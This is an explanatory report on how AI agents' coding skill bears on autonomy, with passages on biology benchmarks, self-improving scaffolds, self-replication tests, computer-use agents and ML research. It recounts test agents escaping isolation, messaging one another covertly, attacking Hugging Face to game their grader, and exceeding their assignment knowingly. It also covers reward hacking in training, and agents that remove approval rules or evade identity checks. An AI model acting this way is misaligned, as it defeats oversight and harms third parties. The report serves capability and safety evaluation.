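The prompts in *BixBench3* specify the methods, so they leave fairly little room for biological judgement. Other benchmarks test it more directly. For *TxBench-PP* (2026), reviewers read 1,834 failed attempts at problems from early drug research. In most of them, the agent had inspected the data and run a plausible analysis but reached a wrong conclusion. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could identify, 71% concerned the choice of method or where to set a cut-off. In one case, an experiment had produced two kinds of protein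 measurement and the agent analysed the wrong one. In some runs of *EpiBench* (2026), which covers the chemical marks and packaging that control genes, the agent calculated the right result but submitted a less well-supported one.

A case from *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, shows that such a failure can look sound. GPT-5.6 Sol had to count small bright spots in the nuclei of cells with normal and altered versions of a protein. Its program ran and produced a table of 266 nuclei, while the reference analysis had 2,062. The program had merged neighbouring nuclei. It also found more spots with one altered version than with the normal one, which reversed the biological conclusion. The agent never looked at the 27 images it had saved, which would have revealed the mistake.

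Weaker models make cruder mistakes. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated research project, several smaller models wrote code that referred to nonexistent columns, a mistake that an error message exposes. In *OmicsBench* (2026), the most common failure for every model was submitting far too many or too few results. Grok 4.3 also invented results or used placeholders in 20% of its labelled failures, compared with at most 7% for any other model.

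### Novices doing the work by hand

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

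Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, and they later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely for those models and users.

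AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it helps to watch someone else perform skills such as keeping a culture free of contamination.

The trial tested mid-2025 models and manual work, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate for AI connected to laboratory robots. Some of the difficulties might be smaller with an agent. The agents in *ABC-Bench* could check their DNA designs by running code, and all of them scored at least 0.70 on Fragment Design when they didn't refuse. Beginners in the trial found accurate pipetting so hard that on the second day the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on to later tasks,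 but liquid-handling robots pipette accurately as a matter of routine. In RAND's hacking challenges, agents succeeded where most novices with chatbots had failed, but those agents could carry out every step themselves.

### What still limits harm when the script works

A script is useless without the equipment it controls, and every physical success described here used a robot that somebody else had bought, installed and connected. The robot may not matter much for a single experiment, since a trained biologist can set up one Gibson assembly by hand in a few minutes. It matters more for someone who wants to run hundreds of experiments or can't pipette accurately.

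Obtaining dangerous materials is a separate obstacle, which neither the *ABC-Bench* experiments nor the study by Hong and colleagues tested. The assistant in the *ABC-Bench* experiments already had the kit, and Hong and colleagues supplied everything participants needed. Programming skill is relevant to this obstacle in one way, because manufacturers use software to check DNA orders. Screening Evasion tests an agent against that software, but not against the full sales procedure.

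A technician also has to load the deck, keep cells alive and notice when a culture looks wrong. Robots can do some of this work, but one robotic arm needs about an hour to learn to remove a bottle cap, so it can't yet replace a technician.

Of these limits, biological knowledge is the hardest to judge from a coding score. An agent gets an error message for a misspelled plate name but not for a contaminated control, an unsuitable dilution or a merged nucleus. A biologist might notice these mistakes, while a novice would probably accept the result. Better robot scripts are therefore most useful to people who have a laboratory, materials and training but can't program well, which seems to describe several of the experts in *ABC-Bench*.

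## Building the software that lets agents run on their own

An agent that works only on computers can continue for as long as its scaffold keeps running, whereas one in a laboratory has to stop until somebody loads the next plate. The scaffold is itself a program that a good enough model could write and repair.

### The parts of a scaffold

Suppose a small company has an agent look after its online shop for a month. The agent's language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time and retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to make up for both. The scaffold's tool interface, which carries out tool calls, also determines how much of each result the model receives. If a tool returns all 10,000 lines of a log, the model may miss the one line about a failed payment.

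The record of commands and results soon grows too long for the model to read. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of memory in which the scaffold saves long outputs as files and shows the model only a short preview and the file's location. If the record is still too long, the model summarises the older parts. A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, such as a refund it promised a customer.

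A task queue tracks unfinished jobs. In Hu and colleagues' version, the model can mark only one job at a time as in progress, and the scaffold reminds it to update the list if it hasn't done so for several rounds. Error recovery handles problems that might otherwise end the run. The scaffold stops commands that take too long, repeats requests that failed because of a bad connection, and restarts the agent from its last saved state after a crash. For a big job, such as rewriting 500 product pages, the scaffold can start parallel copies of the agent. Each begins with an empty record and sends back a short report. The copies need rules about what each may change, as Sumner discovered when his agents disrupted one another's work on Bun.

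People usually write an agent's scaffold, the software that lets it run on its own, and fix it when something goes wrong. If the agent can find and fix faults in its scaffold, its work no longer has to wait for a person. Safety testing also becomes harder, because an agent may later build better tools than the ones it had during the test. If the scaffold contains a safety restriction, such as a rule that a person must approve payments, an agent with permission to edit the scaffold may be able to remove that restriction.

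### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an agent could improve by editing its own scaffold. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on coding problems instead.

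The system started with one simple agent, which had a command line and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its collection, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and programmed it. The system tested the new version and added it to the collection as long as it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Keeping weaker versions turned out to be useful, because the best agent's ancestors include two that had scored worse than the versions before them.

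The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench experiment, but the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. This roughly matched the best open-source scaffold whose score the benchmark's creators had confirmed. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Changes to the agents included viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best.

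Choosing the highest of many scores favours agents that were lucky. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot exercises used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Its SWE-bench score comes from at most 200 of the 500 problems, so it may also be somewhat too high. But luck can't explain most of the gain, because the new scaffold also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the final one, while OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23.0% to 33.0%.

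Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding problems is also better at improving itself. In one comparison that supports this, scores rose at first but levelled off sooner when the original agent wrote every modification than when improved agents wrote them. So within one scaffold, software engineering skill can help an agent improve that same skill.

The underlying model limits that growth, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A better editing tool helps the model use what it knows but gives it no new knowledge. The agents also couldn't change the procedure for choosing and keeping agents, which people had written. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Later systems have relaxed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it is working on a problem.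 *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Neither change removes the limit set by the model. An agent could raise that limit only by doing machine learning research.

### How much a scaffold adds to a strong model

A better scaffold raised the SWE-bench score by 30 points in the 2025 experiment, but it adds very little for the strongest models of late 2026 on the same kind of problem. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line and cannot shorten its record. On 391 SWE-bench Verified problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

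Earlier comparisons had mostly run each combination of model and harness once. Liu and Han also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best, but some models did much better with one harness than another. OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but with Qwen3.8-27B it scored 8 to 9 points lower than both other harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit.

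Scaffolds have more to do on larger tasks. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu and colleagues found that elaborate scaffolds helped less with bug fixing as models improved, but that on open-ended tasks the stronger models were the ones that benefited. They added five components to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on ProgramBench, where agents generate whole repositories. Together, the five components raised the scores of two strong open models by 7.37 and 6.21 points. Specialised file tools and copies of the agent with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, helped most reliably. Shortening the record of the agent's work and using copies with general roles sometimes made the results worse.

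Other researchers report much bigger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one. Some gaps this large may arise because a scaffold is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han mention one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. An unsuitable scaffold can therefore hide much of what a model can do, but on short, well-defined tasks an elaborate scaffold does little better than an adequate one. Across several benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that changing the model moved scores over a range about five times as wide as changing the harness did.

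Weaker models still have more to gain from scaffolds, and a human no longer has to build them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini to use on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. With many of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 did without one, but none did as well as a scaffold based on human ideas.

Someone who wants to misuse a leading model for a short programming task can therefore do nearly as well with a basic scaffold as with an elaborate one. These experiments are weaker evidence about agents that run for months, because the tasks end within hours and the testers supply the computer, the model and the electricity.

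### What an agent needs to stay in operation

To run without its developer's help, an agent needs a computer, a language model and a way to keep both available. Much of this work is software engineering. The agent has to install its scaffold on a server, connect it to a model, start it and restart it when it crashes. If the server lacks a necessary file, the error message will usually include the file's name.

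Other steps depend on people and institutions. Cloud companies charge for their services and may ask for proof of identity. An agent has no passport or face to show a camera, and better coding skill doesn't provide them. It also needs a source of income, legal or illegal, to keep paying its bills. The agent needs access to its model too. Anyone can copy a downloadable model, but an agent based on a closed one must pay for access or steal the weights, the huge file of numbers that makes up the model.

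AISI tested these parts separately in RepliBench, which it published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining money and computers, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% at pass@10 on 15 groups, but on only 9 when AISI counted just the hardest version of each task. Models could rent servers, write programs that spread copies of themselves, and copy weights from systems with simple security. They had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

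A score of 50% at pass@10 is a lenient standard. If the ten attempts are independent, an agent can reach it with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt. Failed attempts can also have consequences, since an agent that submits ten unconvincing identity documents is likely to lose its account.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that two leading models had success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests, and that some models could pass simplified identity checks. AISI still considered self-replication unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because an agent would have to complete several such steps in a row undetected. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports an experiment that linked the technical steps, but on test machines. In all these tests, researchers controlled the environment, and no cloud company was looking for suspicious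 customers.

Keeping a process running is a software task that lasts much longer than the tasks in most benchmarks. Disks fill up, passwords expire, and other companies change the services a program depends on. Suppose an agent faces one problem a day that will shut it down unless it responds correctly. An agent that handles 99% of these problems has a 40% chance of still running after 90 days, while one that handles 99.9% has a 91% chance. A crashed agent can't repair itself, so it needs another program or a second copy to restart it. Better coding should help with all of this, but a test that lasts an afternoon will miss faults that take weeks to appear.

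A human accomplice who opens an account and pays the bills removes the obstacles that programming can't, so the remaining steps are mostly software. RepliBench's results for an agent working alone therefore underestimate what the same agent could do with a little help.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR published accounts in August. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

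OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't do what the task required. They worked together on ways to deceive the program that scored their answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about that program.

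In the process, the agents built many parts of a scaffold for themselves. They wrote programs to split files, send the pieces and reassemble them. One agent that was running out of its allowance passed its research notes to another with the same task and more allowance left, which then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents created personal mailboxes when the main message list became too long, and others copied the idea. The agents also set up automatic monitoring of the resets that sometimes wiped their recent work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this.

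The agents' organisation often worked poorly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Much of the effort was also unnecessary. The agents already had answers that would have received full marks, but they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

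METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine, and relied on AI agents to read most of the enormous transcripts. They warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

Programming skill made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents carried it out. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI's technical report, these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to take part.

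Training also contributed. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that the research model probed off-limits systems increasingly often during part of its training. Automatically scored practice that improves programming can therefore also teach a model to break rules when doing so raises its score.

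The best evidence for separating skill from disposition comes from OpenAI's preliminary follow-up experiments. Models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and scaffold that customers get. The models' weights, and presumably their knowledge of programming, were the same. OpenAI changed the instructions and scaffold together, so the result doesn't show which made the difference, and nobody outside the company has repeated it. Nobody tested a model that had the same training but was worse at programming, which would have shown how much skill the attack required.

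The incident is also poor evidence that agents can keep running without a developer. OpenAI started the copies and supplied the computers they ran on. The agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded. They used other people's accounts instead. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

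## Agents that act through screens and ready-made tools

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote programs for much of what they did. But an agent can also use a computer without writing code, as most office workers do. A computer-use agent looks at screenshots, moves the mouse, clicks and types. Other agents choose from a list of ready-made tools, such as tools for sending email or booking a meeting room. If agents like these can do long jobs alone, a model could act autonomously without being a good programmer, and evaluators could not detect this with coding benchmarks.

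### Three ways to fill in a table

Suppose an agent has to find the price of the same pump on 20 suppliers' websites and put the prices in a spreadsheet. If it works through the screen, it needs about five actions per supplier (typing the address, scrolling to the price, switching to the spreadsheet, typing the number and switching back), or about 100 in total. With two ready-made tools, one that fetches the text of a page and one that adds a row to the spreadsheet, it needs 40 tool calls. It could also write a script that fetches all 20 pages, picks out the prices and saves the table. This takes about four steps, allowing for a failed first run, a correction and a check of the result.

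As in Kremer's O-ring model, one uncorrected mistake spoils the whole table, so the chances of success at the individual steps multiply.

| Way of acting | Steps | Perfect table at 99% per step | Perfect table at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| Tool calls | 40 | 67% | 96% |
| Script | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |

This comparison overstates the script's advantage, because writing a program is much harder than clicking. An agent that writes a fully correct program only 60% of the time would do better with tool calls that each succeed 99% of the time. Agents also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which matters most when there are many steps.

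The methods also produce different mistakes. A slip of the mouse usually spoils one row. With tool calls, the model copies each price itself and may get a digit wrong. A script copies exactly but applies the same rule to every page. If the rule is to take the first number after a pound sign, the script may save the delivery charge instead of the price from three of the sites, without producing an error message. An agent that read those pages would probably notice that the number was a delivery charge.

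### Tool calls compared with code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this choice in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They gave 17 models the same tools and varied only whether the models requested them in Python code (which they called CodeAct), in JSON (a structured format common in tool calls) or in text with a fixed pattern. The 82 tasks, which included planning trips and processing information, usually required several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, succeeded on 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, averaging 5.5, compared with 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON.

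Most of that advantage probably came from loops and from passing one tool's result straight to the next, because the same model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%) when a task needed only one call. The limit of ten turns per task also favoured code, since an agent that makes one call at a time is more likely to run out. Code gave the best or joint best success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but an agent has to program fairly well before code becomes the better way to act. Some weaker models did worse with code, including Claude Instant, which succeeded on 20.7% of tasks with code and 31.7% with JSON.

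In November 2024, Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Once someone has written an MCP server for a service such as a calendar or a sales database, any agent that supports the protocol can list the server's tools and call them. The tool descriptions take up space in the text the model reads. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the descriptions of 58 tools from five servers use about 55,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) before the agent starts work.

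Tool results also take up space. A user might ask an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer's record. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the whole transcript and writes it out again. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying errors. The company's alternative presents each tool as a file. The agent reads only the two files it needs, then writes a program that calls those tools and moves the transcript without the model reading it. In this example, the total falls from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

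That 98.7% saving illustrates a favourable case. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, calling tools from code cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public test of general assistants. In a separate test for the website AIMultiple, Alper found that agents always succeeded with either method, and that code used 78.5% fewer input tokens but took slightly longer. The accuracy gains in Anthropic's tests are much smaller than the 20 points in the 2024 experiment. This may be because newer models are better at keeping track of many tool results, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

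Running programs that a model has just written requires an isolated environment, limits on what the programs can use, and somebody to monitor them. Direct tool calls require less of each. Good programmers may still prefer to work without the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries do the same jobs more effectively.

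### Adding a programmer to a screen agent

Tool calls and scripts need a service that accepts commands from other programs. Many old or proprietary programs have no interface for this, or none that an outsider can use, but almost all of them can be operated through a screen. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. According to Zhu and Cai, the best agent in the original study completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%.

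*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests a system of three agents on OSWorld. A planner divides the job into parts and gives each part to either a programmer, which writes and runs scripts, or a screen operator, which clicks and types. After each part, the planner receives a summary and a new screenshot. The team also ran the system with only one of those two agents working under the planner.

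| Agents available to the planner | Tasks completed | Office software | Browser, email and video player | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer only | 35.7% | 40.9% | 16.2% | 1.1 |
| Screen operator only | 50.7% | 43.5% | 58.8% | 11.2 |
| Both | 60.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 10.2 |

The screen operator alone did better than the programmer alone, mainly because scripts were of little use in the browser, email and video programs. In office software, each worker alone completed just over 40% of the tasks, but together they completed almost 65%. A script can filter a large spreadsheet in one step, while the screen operator handles whatever the script can't reach. Song and colleagues also found that tasks with more steps failed more often, as the pump example would suggest, though longer tasks are probably harder in other ways too.

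The planner's ability mattered more than the programmer's. With OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini in both roles, the system completed 43.4% of the tasks. Replacing only the planner with the larger o3 raised this to 60.8%, while replacing both gave 58.7%. o4-mini may have written short scripts about as well as o3, so the programmer's ability might have mattered more if one of the models tested had been much weaker at programming.

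Agents have since come close to the maximum score on the original tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results for a corrected version of the tasks, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a category for models without a separate channel for running code. But Epoch AI's *OSWorld* describes most of the tasks as needing fewer than ten steps and a few minutes of a person's time, and many don't require a graphical interface. A screen agent can also open a terminal and type a program there, so a score in this category doesn't prove that the agent worked without code.

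### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, from the research group XLANG Lab, introduced a much harder set of 108 tasks in June 2026. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned website. It must read the company's rules, match receipts in an email account with bank records, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The agent should also ask the user about conflicting evidence.

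The benchmark has about 27 checks per task and two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check. The partial score is the average credit for the checks it passes. An expense claim with the right amount and a missing attachment gets zero for full completion but may get most of the partial credit.

At the benchmark's launch, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev has collected later results:

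| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's creators | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Benchmark's creators | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's creators | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not listed | 72.6% |
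| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The benchmark has changed since June, OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline, and Anthropic says it modified both the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1. Small differences between rows therefore mean little. But the rate of full completion has clearly risen a lot in a few months, though even the highest rate in the table is below half.

Which score matters for safety depends on the harm. An agent that has to keep a fraudulent company running must get every filing right, so full completion is the better guide. An agent that copies a customer database but forgets to delete the logs fails by that standard, even though it has stolen the data.

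In the launch results, success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. The researchers found that the agents could usually click and program well enough, but failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. Some tasks were also hard for reasons that no coding test would reveal. In one, an advertisement moved around the screen, and by the time an agent decided to click the close button, the button had moved.

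### How much code the computer-use agents write

The strongest computer-use agents of mid-2026 wrote code when they could. All the agents in the OSWorld 2.0 experiments worked from screenshots, yet 24.7% of their actions were terminal commands, compared with 27.4% that were clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to other programs. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and the same share on the visible interface.

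Code saved steps, as in the pump example, but so did sending several clicks at once, which requires no programming. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that after 150 steps GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7%, while Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. After 500 steps they were almost equal, at 49.5% and 49.1%. Part of the early gap arose because GPT-5.5 could take several actions in one step and Opus 4.7, in that comparison, could not. When Opus 4.8 was allowed to do this, its average fell from 190 steps to 103, and its full completion rate rose from 18.5% to 20.6%.

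GPT-5.5, which used code, earned no credit on 19% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7, but it did not complete more tasks. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row that it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible spreadsheet and kept its structure intact, but missed one person's approval. The comparison can't show which style is better, because the two models differ in many other ways and the researchers analysed only one run of each model per task.

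An agent that can program can also bypass the visible interface. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did so in about a third of their runs, for example by using the browser's programming functions to read information that the page didn't display. This is often just a shortcut, but an agent that sends a payment request directly may never see the warning or confirmation prompt that a website shows before a payment.

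### Tools that somebody else programmed

An agent can book a flight with one tool call because engineers at the airline and the toolmaker wrote and tested a lot of code and handled the unusual cases. The model only has to choose the right tool and fill in the names and dates. Anthropic reports that the most common errors in tool calls are choosing the wrong tool and filling in its inputs incorrectly.

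Toolmakers can reduce both errors without changing the model. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% when it could search a large collection of tools instead of reading all the descriptions at the start. Adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated requests from 72% to 90%. Other people's programming can therefore make a model with mediocre coding ability a more effective agent.

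Ready-made tools now extend beyond office work. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace with an MCP server through which an agent can search for people, advertise a job, inspect evidence of the finished work, and release the payment. A study of 303 jobs on the site traced 99 of them to MCP or to the keys that programs use to identify themselves. Some jobs on the site involved credential fraud, impersonation or getting past identity checks. The study covers one site at one point in time, and a person can also post jobs through a program, so the 99 jobs don't prove that agents acted alone. Still, RepliBench found that agents had trouble with identity checks, and an agent with money could pay a person to pass one without doing any programming.

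Anthropic previewed a similar standard for equipment in August 2026. It would let agents discover and operate different programmable devices through a common set of drivers, programs that translate general commands into ones a particular machine accepts. If laboratories adopt something like it, an agent may no longer need to write much of the robot code that ABC-Bench tests, but it would still need biological knowledge and materials.

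Tool calls are also easier to control than clicks, because the service receiving a call can check who sent it, record it and refuse it. These protections depend on how carefully someone set the permissions. Zhu and Cai point out that a weak model can receive broad credentials.

### When rankings on coding and computer use differ

The best programming models in 2025 were not always the best computer-use agents, which suggests that computer use doesn't depend mainly on programming skill. In Song and colleagues' comparison, o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest programming models, completed 23.0% of OSWorld tasks when it controlled the screen by itself. UI-TARS-1.5, a model with only 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to operate screens, completed 25.4%, and OpenCUA, another specialist, completed 33.8%.

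o3 was probably weakest at locating things on the screen. When another small model turned its plans into precise clicks, the pair completed 51.0% of OSWorld tasks. A developer who had tested o3 alone would have concluded that it was a poor computer-use agent, although it only needed a small model to place its clicks.

There are similar cases in 2026, but the evidence is weaker. Yutori's computer-use model, Navigator n2, has a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0, slightly above the 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the top score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Yutori reported its own result, and OpenAI gives Sol 65.7% on the offline tasks, so the order could easily be reversed. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists two specialist models with 8 billion parameters far above GPT-5.2, at 8.6%. Such a low score for such a capable model suggests that the model was poorly connected to the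 test.

The two abilities can also improve at different rates. On the same offline office tasks, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 72.6%, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. According to the software vendor MindStudio, Astra gained only a few points or none on coding benchmarks such as DeepSWE and FrontierCode, so those benchmarks alone would not have shown its improvement at office work.

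None of these comparisons includes a leading computer-use agent that programs badly. The specialists that beat o3 still failed at least two-thirds of the tasks, and the models at the top of OSWorld 2.0 are all strong programmers. Both kinds of work may require much the same persistence and reasoning, or the same few companies may train their models heavily on both.

### What a low coding score leaves open

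A model with a low coding score may still be able to act autonomously. Many harmful tasks can tolerate mistakes, unlike the pump example, where one wrong click or tool call spoils the whole table. Suppose a model that fails most of SWE-bench Pro has an email tool and a list of 500 businesses, and its user asks it to send each one a false invoice. Each invoice takes a couple of tool calls and no code, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. At a 95% success rate, the model sends about 475 invoices correctly.

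An evaluator needs to know which tools and accounts an agent like this will have, and to test it with them. A coding score is more informative when the harmful task requires a tool that nobody has built, such as an exploit for a newly discovered flaw. Even then, a model may be able to run the exploit once a person or a better model has written it.

Existing benchmarks don't measure how much an agent could do without code. OSWorld 2.0 lets agents open a terminal. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks deliberately combine screens, command lines, code and browsers. Evaluators could measure the difference by running the same tasks with and without the terminal and other ways of running code. Song and colleagues came close to this in 2025 with an experiment in which the screen operator alone completed half of the original OSWorld tasks. Nobody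 has published the same comparison for a leading model on tasks that take a person an hour or more.

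## From software engineering to machine learning research

Machine learning research depends on programming far more than office work does. To test an idea, a researcher writes and runs a program that trains a model, then compares the result with another program's. An agent that programs well can do much of this, but somebody still has to decide which ideas to test and what the results mean.

### The parts of a research project

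Suppose a team wants to know whether a small language model learns arithmetic better when its training problems are ordered from easy to hard. Research engineering, the programming involved in machine learning research, makes up two of the project's six parts and contributes to two more.

| Part | In the example | Research engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that the order of the problems is worth studying | No |
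| Designing an experiment | Comparing sorted with shuffled problems, with ten runs of each because results vary by chance | Partly, since the plan has to fit the available computers |
| Implementing it | Writing the code that sorts the problems and trains the models | Yes |
| Running it at scale | Starting the runs on many processors and restarting those that crash | Yes |
| Interpreting the result | Judging whether a two-point gain is real and what caused it | Partly, since the analysis needs code |
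| Deciding what comes next | Trying a larger model, changing the question or giving up | No |

Programming errors in this work aren't always obvious. If a bug in the sorting code drops the hardest problems, the training runs finish without an error message and the model comes out slightly worse. The team may then conclude that sorting is a bad idea. An agent will find a bug like this only if it suspects the result and looks for another explanation, so even the programming parts need some scientific judgement.

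Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks in six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its researchers rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). They made the list partly because forecasters were relying on whatever was easiest to measure. They point out that adapting a small model is very different from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

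### Three benchmarks for research engineering

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI built the benchmark in *MLE-bench* (2024) from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a given dataset. Engineers picked the competitions by hand from 586 candidates, as *AutoMLGen* (2025) describes, and each comes with a problem description, data and a local grading program. The agent has 24 hours to prepare the data, train models and submit its predictions. Its score is then compared with those people achieved in the real competition. In the original tests, the best combination of model and scaffold, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

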